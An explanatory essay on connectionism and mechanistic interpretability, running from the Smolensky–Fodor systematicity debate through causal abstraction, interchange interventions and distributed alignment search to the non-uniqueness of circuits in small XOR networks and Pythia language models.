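In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky argued that networks compute below the level of symbols. A concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern across many nodes, and a single node stands for something finer, if we can describe it at all. The exact laws concern activations and weights, and rules about whole concepts only approximate them, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics. NETtalk eventually pronounced every soft "c" in its training words correctly, so the rule that "c"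 is soft before "e" describes its behaviour well. On Smolensky's view, this doesn't show that the network applies that rule at any step.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied the same year in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and called this feature of thought systematicity. The standard theory explains it by holding that both thoughts contain the same symbols in different arrangements, and that the same processes operate on both. A network with one node for each thought could have a node for the first and none for the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks can't explain thinking unless their representations have parts, and that networks with such representations merely implement a symbol system, so the standard theory remains the right account of the mind.

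NETtalk's input layer shows why the complaint is partly justified. It has a separate node for "c" in each of the seven positions, with separate weights, so what the network learns about "c" in one position doesn't automatically carry over to the others. It still learns to handle "c" in every position because the text moves through the window during training, which puts each letter in all seven positions.

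Smolensky answered with a way of storing structured thoughts as patterns in which no part belongs to a single word. Suppose Mary is represented by the list (1, 2), John by (3, 1), the lover's role by (1, 1) and the loved one's role by (1, −1). Multiplying each entry for a person by each entry for their role gives (1, 1, 2, 2) for Mary as lover and (3, −3, 1, −1) for John as loved. Adding these gives (4, −2, 3, 1), the activations of four nodes that together represent "Mary loves John". The same method gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for "John loves Mary". To recover the lover from the pattern for "Mary loves John", we average 4 with −2 and 3 with 1, which gives (1, 2), the list for Mary.

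Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Mary's own pattern is not present in the sum, so it can't cause anything, whereas the word "Mary" is present whenever someone writes the sentence. This seems too strict as a general objection, because a later layer can do the averaging and respond to the result. Their other objection is harder to answer. People can build networks with or without Smolensky's method, so networks as such give no reason to expect systematic thought. Defenders reply that symbol systems don't guarantee it either, since a programmer could write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John".

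In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Jeffrey Elman tested whether training could make a network sensitive to structure. He trained one to predict the next word in sentences with nested clauses, such as one about a man who chases dogs that chase cats. Its hidden activity came to encode grammatical relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the network's predictions respected the grammar perfectly even in new sentences, but the vocabulary was only 23 words. Gary Marcus objected that such networks fail with unfamiliar words, and Steven Phillips answered that classical systems handle them no better.

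The dilemma also assumes that structure in thought requires matching structure in the vehicles. In *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, Hurley (1998) distinguishes the structure of a person's thoughts from the structure of the processes that make them possible, and warns against confusing the two. If she is right, the lack of word-like parts in hidden activity doesn't settle whether a network can have structured thoughts. And if a network does implement symbols, finding out how could still be important, especially if it does so only approximately and the approximation explains its mistakes.

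### A network with no separate beliefs

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion from the way networks store information. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) they pointed out that everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate items. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to read her email and to see her research assistant, yet we assume that on a particular day she may have gone for only one of them.

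Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input nodes, four hidden nodes and one output node to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. They then trained a second network on the same statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights all differed from those of the first network, and no single weight or node stored the extra statement. Because every weight helped to store many statements, they thought it made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

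In *Connectionist Minds* (1990), Andy Clark used NETtalk to answer the claim that the two networks shared nothing a psychologist could describe. Networks with quite different weights had the same clusters of hidden activity, so we can miss what networks have in common if we look only at weights and single nodes. This is a good answer to the claim but a weaker defence of beliefs, because hidden activity disappears when the input changes, while Alice still believes that she has an assistant when she is asleep.

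Another response is to deny that beliefs must be stored separately. The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" contains no such statement either, but the description still predicts its moves. This response is harder to apply to Alice. We could say that reading her email was her reason for going if she would have stayed at home without that reason. But in the small network, removing one statement by retraining would also shift the weights that store the others. The 1990 comparison did not test whether another method could remove a statement cleanly.

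### Whether NETtalk uses its clusters

The split between vowels and consonants may owe less to the hidden nodes than it seems to. In the output code, the features for tongue height and tenseness belong almost entirely to vowels, while features such as stop and nasal belong to consonants. The target outputs therefore already fell into two groups before training. Shea describes the split as an intermediate classification on the way to individual phonemes, and takes NETtalk to have one output node per phoneme. But its output nodes stood for features, and the network could get each feature right without first sorting letters into vowels and consonants.

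The inputs may account for some of the rest. All the pairs that involve the letter "a" share an active input node in the middle position, which makes their hidden patterns more similar even with random weights. Vowels also tend to have consonants as neighbours, so the letters around them are similar on average. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report running the same analysis on an untrained network or on the output codes, comparisons that would show how much of the tree came from learning.

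The damage experiments on NETtalk changed all the weights at random, which can show that the network is robust but not what a particular pattern of hidden activity does. A more informative experiment would use the sounds /p/ and /b/, whose codes differ only in voicing. It would take the hidden activity for a "p", add the average pattern for /b/ and subtract the average pattern for /p/. If the network uses that difference for voicing, the voicing node should switch on while the labial and stop nodes stay on. The computers of 1987 could have run this test. Cluster analysis can't replace it because it only sorts recorded activity.

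Copying the whole hidden pattern from a "b" into NETtalk must produce a /b/, whether or not clusters play any role, because all the information that reaches the output nodes passes through the same 80 hidden nodes. Changing the pattern is informative only if the change is limited to the part that supposedly carries voicing, so the researcher needs a hypothesis about how the pattern divides.

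## A same-or-different network and the search for its algorithm

In 2023 a group at Stanford published a training method for finding how a network's hidden activity divides into parts, and demonstrated it on a small network that must determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs, as with two squares and two circles, or differ in both pairs, as with a square and a circle followed by a triangle and a star. The answer is no if the objects match in only one pair, as with two squares followed by a triangle and a star.

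Researchers call this task hierarchical equality. David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983, and psychologists use it to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. According to Geiger and colleagues, humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not. Children as young as two can do it with help from explicit symbols, and chimpanzees need similar help. Some researchers took this as a sign that the task requires a symbolic system, and Gary Marcus argued that neural networks would not generalise correctly.

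### Comparing the comparisons

The obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second pair, and then the two results. Geiger and colleagues write it as a circuit whose four inputs, A₁ to A₄, stand for the objects and are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The answer C is 1, meaning yes, if B₁ and B₂ are equal. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C is 1.

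The circuit is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides one of these rules. If we hold B₂ at 1 while the input is (1, 0, 1, 0), B₂ no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C changes to 0.

Other algorithms solve the task. One algorithm could store all sixteen possible inputs with their answers. Another could keep the first object and do all the comparing in the last step. Neither has anything corresponding to B₂ to intervene on, just as the counting cash register had no carry to change.

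### A network with known parts

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to carry out the circuit's algorithm. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden nodes and one output node. The nodes in the first hidden layer take differences between inputs:

node 1 = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

node 2 = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

node 3 = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

node 4 = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs match, nodes 1 and 2 are both 0. If they differ, one node is 1 and the other is 0, depending on which input is larger. Neither node alone is enough to tell whether the inputs match, because each is also 0 for one of the differing pairs. Node 1, for example, is 0 for (0, 1). Together, the two nodes encode "first pair same" by being equal, and nodes 3 and 4 encode "second pair same" in the same way.

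The sum of nodes 1 and 2 is d₁, and the sum of nodes 3 and 4 is d₂. Each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The second hidden layer computes max(0, d₁ − d₂), max(0, d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output node adds the first two values, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and replaces a negative total with 0. An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 1). The total is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, so the output is 0 and the answer is yes. For (1, 0, 0, 0), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second is (1, 0, 1, 0). The total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is no.

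The paper prints the last two output weights as 0.99, without the minus sign used here. If those two weights were positive, the network would misclassify every input with two differing pairs.

| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | Output with −0.99 | Output with +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | yes | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |
| same | different | no | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) |
| different | same | no | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) |
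| different | different | yes | 0 (yes) | 1.98 (no) |

The missing minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The example simplifies a larger network from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), and the formula for that network has minus signs in both places.

### Swapping one intermediate result

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source, records the activations of some nodes, and then runs it on the base with those nodes set to the recorded values. For example, with (1, 0, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, nodes 3 and 4 are both 0 in the source run. Setting them to 0 during the base run changes the first hidden layer to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer from yes to no.

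The algorithm makes the same change. The second pair matches in the source, so B₂ is 1 there. If we copy this 1 into the run on the base, B₁ stays 0, so the two comparisons disagree and C is 0. Any other source with a matching second pair would have the same effect, whatever its first pair.

The test is useful because a claim can fail it. One that fails is the claim that node 3 alone holds the second comparison, as shown by the same base, (1, 0, 1, 0), with (1, 0, 0, 1) as the source. In both inputs, the two values in the second pair differ, so copying B₂ changes nothing in the algorithm and its answer remains yes. But node 3 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source. Copying node 3 alone leaves nodes 3 and 4 both at 0, as if the second pair matched, and the network's output changes to no.

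Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For nodes 3 and 4 together, it is 100%. For node 3 alone, the second pair has four possible values in the base and four in the source, and the answers agree in eleven of the sixteen combinations. The claim about node 3 alone is false, but its IIA is still about 69%, on a task where guessing would score 50%.

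### The definition in symbols

These tests check instances of a general relation, causal abstraction. Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and H the high-level model, here the algorithm. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run(L with i) is the full list of values in the network after the intervention, and τ is a function that re-describes such a list as values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in the permitted set,

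τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

The left side means intervening on the network, running it, and then re-describing the result. The right side means re-describing the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it. In the example, i sets nodes 3 and 4 to 0, ω(i) sets B₂ to 1, and both sides end with C at 0.

The simplest kind is constructive abstraction. Each variable X in the algorithm gets a group of nodes, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that turns the group's activations into a value of X. No node belongs to more than one group, and some may belong to none. Here the group for B₂ is nodes 3 and 4, and its function gives 1 if their activations are equal and 0 otherwise. The nodes in the second hidden layer belong to no group, because the algorithm has no step corresponding to that layer.

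Geiger and colleagues define π only for activations that some input produces, because we could misclassify a pair by applying it to others. Suppose we force nodes 3 and 4 both to 1, which no input can do. This makes d₂ equal to 2, and the network behaves as though the second pair differed. If we applied π carelessly, we would classify the pair as the same because the two nodes are equal. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because they copy their values from actual runs.

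Trained networks rarely divide into separate groups like this, so Geiger and colleagues allow a translation before the grouping. The translation is a reversible function that re-describes the network in new variables, and together with the grouping it makes up the alignment map. Under their principle "No Computation without Abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if some alignment map makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the system. Later in the paper, they are inclined to accept this condition as sufficient as well as necessary.

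### When the step lies between the nodes

Rotation is a simple translation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a network that computes AND from two inputs. Its two hidden nodes mix the inputs:

node 1 = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

node 2 = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if the nodes' values add up to more than 1.8. For the input (1, 1), the values are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. No other input gives a sum as high as 1.8, so the network is always right.

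Node 1 does not hold the first input, as a test with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source shows. On the base, the nodes are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first input's value in the algorithm is replaced with its value from the source, the algorithm computes "true AND true", which is true. If node 1's value is replaced in the same way, the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and its answer is false. Someone who looked only at single nodes would conclude that the network does not represent its two inputs separately.

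But 0.94 × node 1 + 0.34 × node 2 always equals the first input, and −0.34 × node 1 + 0.94 × node 2 always equals the second. These are the coordinates of the same point after rotating the axes by 20 degrees, so the first input is encoded along a direction between the two node axes. On the new axes, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which converts back to node activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true".

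In a larger layer nobody can guess the right axes. Distributed alignment search finds them by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables, and starts with an arbitrary rotation R. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the answer the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap. With a single source, the search replaces the layer's activations with

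h_new = R⁻¹(kept part of R·h_base + swapped part of R·h_source).

The method rotates the activations from both runs, exchanges the chosen coordinates, and rotates back. The network then finishes its calculation. If its answer differs from the algorithm's, gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed.

### What the search found

The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality. They encoded each object as a list of four random numbers and tested the networks on objects that had not appeared in training. The networks made no mistakes, so they had learned something about sameness that did not depend on particular objects, contrary to what sceptics had predicted.

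The researchers then compared three algorithms that each solve the task. One computes both comparisons as intermediate results. Another computes only the first comparison and leaves the rest to the last step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. For each algorithm, they looked for a rotation and for groups of ordinary nodes. These are the IIA scores in the first hidden layer, with the best rotation for each network size.

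| Intermediate results | Rotation, 16 nodes | Rotation, 32 nodes | Groups of neighbouring nodes | Node groups closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With a rotation, the network got a perfect score, behaving exactly as the two-comparison algorithm predicts. Without one, the best score was 0.73, not much better than the 69% that node 3 scored for a false claim in the hand-built network. The perfect score used eight dimensions for each comparison, which together fill a 16-node layer. Using two dimensions for each comparison gave 0.97, and using one gave 0.88.

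In the 16-node network, the best score for both comparisons fell to 0.57 in the second hidden layer and to 0.50, which is chance, in the third. This is consistent with the algorithm if the network has begun to combine the comparisons by then, but the scores alone do not show when it does so.

Some set of nodes may still match a step. The search over nodes covered only groups of neighbours, and the order of nodes within a layer is arbitrary, so another method of choosing nodes could beat it, with 0.73 against 0.60. Sixteen nodes can be assigned to the first comparison, the second or neither in about 43 million ways, so there may be a better grouping that neither method found.

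The search for rotations can also miss one that exists. This must have happened in the 16-node network, where the score for the first comparison alone was only 0.90, even though a rotation that separates both comparisons also separates the first. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a step.

High scores can also mislead, because the search tries to make the network agree with the algorithm. The published figures are the best of three attempts, measured on the same examples used to train the rotation. The researchers also ran the search on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. No rotation raised the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but the IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen input numbers, even though these networks had learned nothing. This check supports the result for a 16-node layer, but it is also a reason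 for caution about high scores in large networks, which contain far more accidental structure for a search to find.

### What a perfect score can hide

Swapping "first pair same" between two runs might work because the chosen dimensions hold the two objects themselves, since copying both objects also copies the relation between them. To test this, the researchers tried to split the dimensions for the first comparison further, so that one part would hold the identity of the first object. The IIA of that part was 0.51 at best. They concluded that the network encodes the relation without the objects, and that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

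The same test gave a different result for BERT, a language model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because taxis are cars. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. A simple algorithm for this task needs only two intermediate results, whether there is a negation and whether one word implies the other. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, the search found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for both.

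But the dimensions that seemed to hold "taxi implies car" split almost perfectly into a part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The researchers described the result as a data structure that holds two words. BERT had not yet worked out the relation at that point, or at least the swap gave no evidence that it had. (The paper prints the same nine scores for groups of neighbouring nodes in both experiments, so those for BERT are probably a copying error.)

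A perfect IIA is therefore compatible with more than one account of what a group of dimensions holds. For the small network, the failure to split supports the stronger account, but the search is known to miss things. The researchers also looked only for the first object's identity, though they could have tested other properties of the pair.

If the stronger account is right, Fodor and Pylyshyn could point to the network as an example of a symbolic procedure in another medium, since the researchers themselves say the difference is one of implementation. The example is modest, because the algorithm has two yes-or-no variables and a fixed order of steps, and it doesn't build new expressions out of old ones, which thoughts about John and Mary seem to require.

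### Later versions of the method

In the original search, a researcher had to choose the number of dimensions and try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step by training a mask along with the rotation. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, which sets how much of the source's value to copy. The paper studied Alpaca, a language model far larger than the equality networks, on the task of judging whether a price lies between two others.

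*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still uses this method to study how language models keep to the right pronoun for a person, and takes a high IIA to mean that a model faithfully implements the hypothesis. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for where it is in the network. Since the search starts from a proposed algorithm, it can confirm that the algorithm fits but can't find one that nobody has thought of.

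Another problem is that swaps may create activation patterns that no input produces, because half of the coordinates come from one run and half from another. The network's answer might then depend on behaviour that never matters in ordinary use, much as forcing nodes 3 and 4 both to 1 made the hand-built network act strangely. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up this problem. It also allows part of activation space to have no effect on behaviour, so the search need not assign every dimension to a step.

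### What performs the step

In the hand-built network, a group of nodes literally performs a step. Nodes 3 and 4 compare the second pair and do nothing else.

The alignment in the table has no such label in the trained network. A subspace represents the first comparison. It is the part of activation space that certain directions span, like a flat sheet within a room, and every node may contribute to each direction. The same sixteen nodes perform both comparisons, but the comparisons are still separate, since swapping one leaves the other unchanged.

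A subspace corresponds to the variable of whether the first pair matches. Within that subspace, the network reaches one set of points when the pair matches and another when it doesn't, and each set corresponds to one value of the variable. These sets resemble Shea's clusters, except that the search picks out directions by their effect on the network's answer rather than by the spacing of recorded activity.

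Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for a vehicle to represent a property. The vehicle must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent the property. B₂ meets all three in the algorithm. It normally matches the facts about the second pair, the answer depends on it, and if we force it to 0 when the pair matches, both it and the answer are wrong. They suggest that whatever corresponds to B₂ in a network inherits its content. This works well for nodes 3 and 4, and it seems to work no worse for a subspace.

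### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Their second circuit is harder to accept. It has the same four inputs, and its first intermediate variable, D₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. Its second, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. For (1, 0, 1, 0), D₁ is 0 while D₂ and C are 1. No variable holds the result of comparing the second pair. Nothing else uses D₁, so we could delete it without changing any answer.

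Yet anyone who knows D₁ and D₂ can work out whether the second pair matches. If the final answer is yes, for example, the second pair must match when the first pair does and differ when it doesn't. In general, the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. We can therefore replace D₂ with a reconstructed variable, B₂, that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. This loses no information, because we can recover D₂ from D₁ and B₂. Under the new description, the second circuit becomes the original one, so it meets the condition for implementing the algorithm.

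The interventions show how indirect this is. To set the first comparison to 1, we must fix D₁ at 1 and also change D₂ so that it indicates only whether the second pair matches. (The paper's text says these replacements set the comparison to 0, but that would require D₁ to be 0, and D₂ to be 1 when the second pair differs.) To set the reconstructed B₂ to 1, we must set D₂ to the value of D₁. A rotation also makes each node's new value depend on other nodes, but only through weighted sums.

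Geiger and colleagues conclude that the vehicle here is an operation on the system and can't be a set of points in activation space. The operation puts the circuit into the state of representing that the first pair matches. It reverses the circuit's answer when the input begins (1, 0). When the input begins (1, 1), it changes none of the circuit's behaviour, and in that sense the circuit already represents the match.

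They consider the three conditions plainly satisfied, but the condition about use is open to doubt. D₁ carries the information about the first pair, and the circuit does not use it. A defender can reply that the vehicle includes more than D₁. The only fact about the first two inputs that affects D₂ is whether they match, so the circuit is sensitive to the match even though it never records the result separately. The same is true of a stored table of sixteen answers. If this sensitivity counts as use, any system that gives the right answers uses the comparison, and the condition no longer distinguishes one algorithm from another.

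One way to exclude the second circuit is to allow only rotations, because reconstructing B₂ requires checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, and no weighted sum of the two can do this with a single threshold. Some restriction seems necessary, given the result about unrestricted alignment maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the broad definition of implementation and ask separately whether an algorithm explains a system well, which they connect with how well it predicts answers to new inputs.

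Allowing only rotations would also miss some information that networks use. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and its position in the pattern's size. When the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line at very different scales, so no rotation can put them on separate axes. The networks use the stored positions, since they repeat the sequence in the right order.

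## A tiny XOR network that fits several algorithms

If we start from one algorithm and search a network for it, we may find a perfect fit, but other algorithms might fit just as well. Ruling this out means checking every candidate, which is feasible only in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute XOR, short for "exclusive or". XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

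One way to compute XOR is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". We can call this the not-both algorithm, because it checks whether at least one input is 1 and rules out the case where both are. Another way is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which we can call the only-one algorithm, because it checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1.

| a, b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | a XOR b |
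|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate results. For the input (1, 1), both intermediate results are 1 in the not-both algorithm and 0 in the only-one algorithm.

### Two ways to search

The networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three nodes each, and one output, which makes 18 connections. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some connections and delete the rest, few enough for a computer to try them all.

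Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. In "where-then-what", the researcher first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is deleted. The researcher then interprets the circuit by deciding which activations of each node count as 1 and which logical operation the node performs. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for where the network implements it. Distributed alignment search uses this second strategy and scores each possible location by IIA, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

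Neither strategy gave a unique explanation. Where-then-what found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or roughly 45,000 explanations of one small network. What-then-where found 159 perfect matches for two different algorithms. So the researchers could not say which circuit computed XOR, what a given circuit was doing, which algorithm the network used, or where in the network that algorithm was.

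They also varied the network's size, task and training, and examined untrained networks and one trained on handwritten digits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* follows up on the same question with small networks trained on logical tasks. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that push a network towards using fewer connections were only weakly associated with a unique circuit. Networks trained on simpler tasks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits, which suggests that many of the circuits counted are variants of one mechanism.

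### How two algorithms can both fit

A network built by hand in the same shape shows how both XOR algorithms can score perfectly. It uses five of its six hidden nodes:

node 1 = max(0, a − b)

node 2 = max(0, b − a)

node 3 = max(0, a + b − 1)

node 4 = max(0, node 1 + node 2 + node 3)

node 5 = max(0, node 3)

The output is node 4 minus node 5, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| a, b | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Output |
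|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first hidden layer, nodes 1 and 2 match the intermediate results of the only-one algorithm. If we copy their values from one run into another, the network's answer changes exactly as that algorithm predicts, because node 3 adds the same amount to nodes 4 and 5, and these amounts cancel in the output. In the second hidden layer, nodes 4 and 5 match "a or b" and "a and b", the intermediate results of the not-both algorithm, and copying their values between runs also gives the answer that algorithm predicts every time. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 1.

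These two explanations describe different layers, so they don't conflict. A longer algorithm includes both explanations. It checks for a alone, b alone, and a and b together, combines these into "at least one", and then rules out "both". Each short algorithm would be wrong only as a description of the whole computation.

Looking for a circuit first creates a real conflict between interpretations. We can delete nodes 3 and 5, and nodes 1, 2 and 4 will still give the right answer for every input. In this circuit, node 4 is active when exactly one input is 1, so we would interpret it as computing XOR. But in the complete network, node 4 is also active for (1, 1), so there it computes "a or b". Deleting nodes 3 and 5 changed what node 4 does, so the interpretation that fits the circuit is false for the complete network.

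### One computation described twice

Some of the 536 interpretations per circuit may differ only in their labels. In the hand-built network, we can say that node 5 computes "a and b" and count its active state as 1, or that it computes "not both" and count its inactive state as 1. The second labeling changes the formula for XOR from "(a or b) and not (a and b)" to "(a or b) and (not both)", but the network is the same, and both formulas predict the same result for every intervention. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they decide which voltage to call 1 in an electronic gate.

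An appendix to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives two formulas that use the same nodes with the labels reversed. If a circuit uses all six hidden nodes and each label can be reversed independently, relabelling alone turns one interpretation into 2⁶ = 64. The average of 536 interpretations is therefore a poor measure of how many different computations a circuit might be carrying out.

Two descriptions can also both be true when one is more detailed than the other. Two of the algorithms for hierarchical equality could fit the same network almost perfectly because one leaves out a comparison that the other includes.

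Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose counting two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. This rule directly answers Méloux and colleagues because it compares whole families of networks, which avoids having to choose between individual circuits.

The rule gives sensible results for XOR. Any network that fits a formula also fits its relabelled version, so the two versions are equivalent. The not-both and only-one algorithms are not equivalent, even though the hand-built network fits both. A smaller network in which only nodes 1 and 2 feed the output fits the only-one algorithm but not the not-both algorithm. Its hidden activity is the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so nothing in its hidden layer can correspond to "a and b".

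However, whether a model fits an interpretation depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that without any limit on the maps, the rule no longer distinguishes between algorithms, because any algorithm for the task will then fit, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. We therefore have to decide what counts as a fit before we can use the rule to judge whether two interpretations are the same.

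### Prediction, control and stricter criteria

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation as long as the explanations we have let us predict and control the network. This is reasonable for prediction, since any of the 85 circuits gives the right answers, but control is harder. Suppose node 6 of the hand-built network, previously idle, also adds up nodes 1 and 2 and sends the total to the output. The network's answers stay the same, and nodes 1, 2 and 4 still form a perfect circuit, but so do nodes 1, 2 and 6. An engineer who knew only about the circuit with node 4 might switch that node off to stop the network from answering 1, but node 6 would keep it answering 1.

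If we want a single explanation, we could set stricter criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. The weakest requires only that a circuit contain some component whose removal breaks it, while the strongest requires that no working circuit have fewer components. Even the strongest doesn't single out one circuit here, because the circuits with node 4 and node 6 have three nodes each and no smaller circuit works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical methods, describes a similar case in which the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

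Minimality can also conflict with other criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that researchers want circuits to be faithful to the model's behaviour, complete and minimal, but cannot always have all three. A complete account of the network with the extra node must mention both node 4 and node 6, but a minimal circuit must leave one out.

More varied experiments are a better remedy in this case. Switching off node 4 and node 6 separately and then together shows that either node is enough but the network needs at least one. This supports a single explanation, that the network passes the same result along two routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied experiments when a network contains several causes that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. When the evidence merely fits too many models, as happens when researchers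 only record activations, the paper recommends restricting the explanations they consider.

But more experiments may not be enough, because 159 matches for XOR passed every swap between runs, which is already a richer test than deleting parts of a network. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post from a project on small networks and logic gates, found that counterfactual tests ruled out more candidates than observation or intervention alone, but still left it unclear which connections belong to the circuit.

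*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than only the one their method found. It allows that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but argues that anyone who believes this needs evidence that singles that algorithm out. That seems right, and it means the XOR results don't refute the belief, though they do show that the usual tests can't establish it, even when a computer has tried every candidate.

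### Whether larger networks are different

Results from tiny networks may not hold for large ones. A language model has far more components, which allows more alternative circuits, but it also does many tasks at once, which may limit how freely researchers can reinterpret its parts. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers have tested samples of them.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models in the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, producing D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the copied words and word fragments were in the training data.

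The circuits for rare and common items contained different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on inputs of the same kind also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism.

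To check whether their tests could detect different mechanisms, they used small models trained to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Other experiments had confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components in six of these models, and the tests correctly detected a difference. However, the circuits consisted of connections between large components, so the tests could have missed differences within a component.

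*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite. Varying seven defensible methodological choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, since changing only the inputs may be a milder test than changing the method. Together they suggest that we learn little from finding two different circuits until we check whether they do the same thing.

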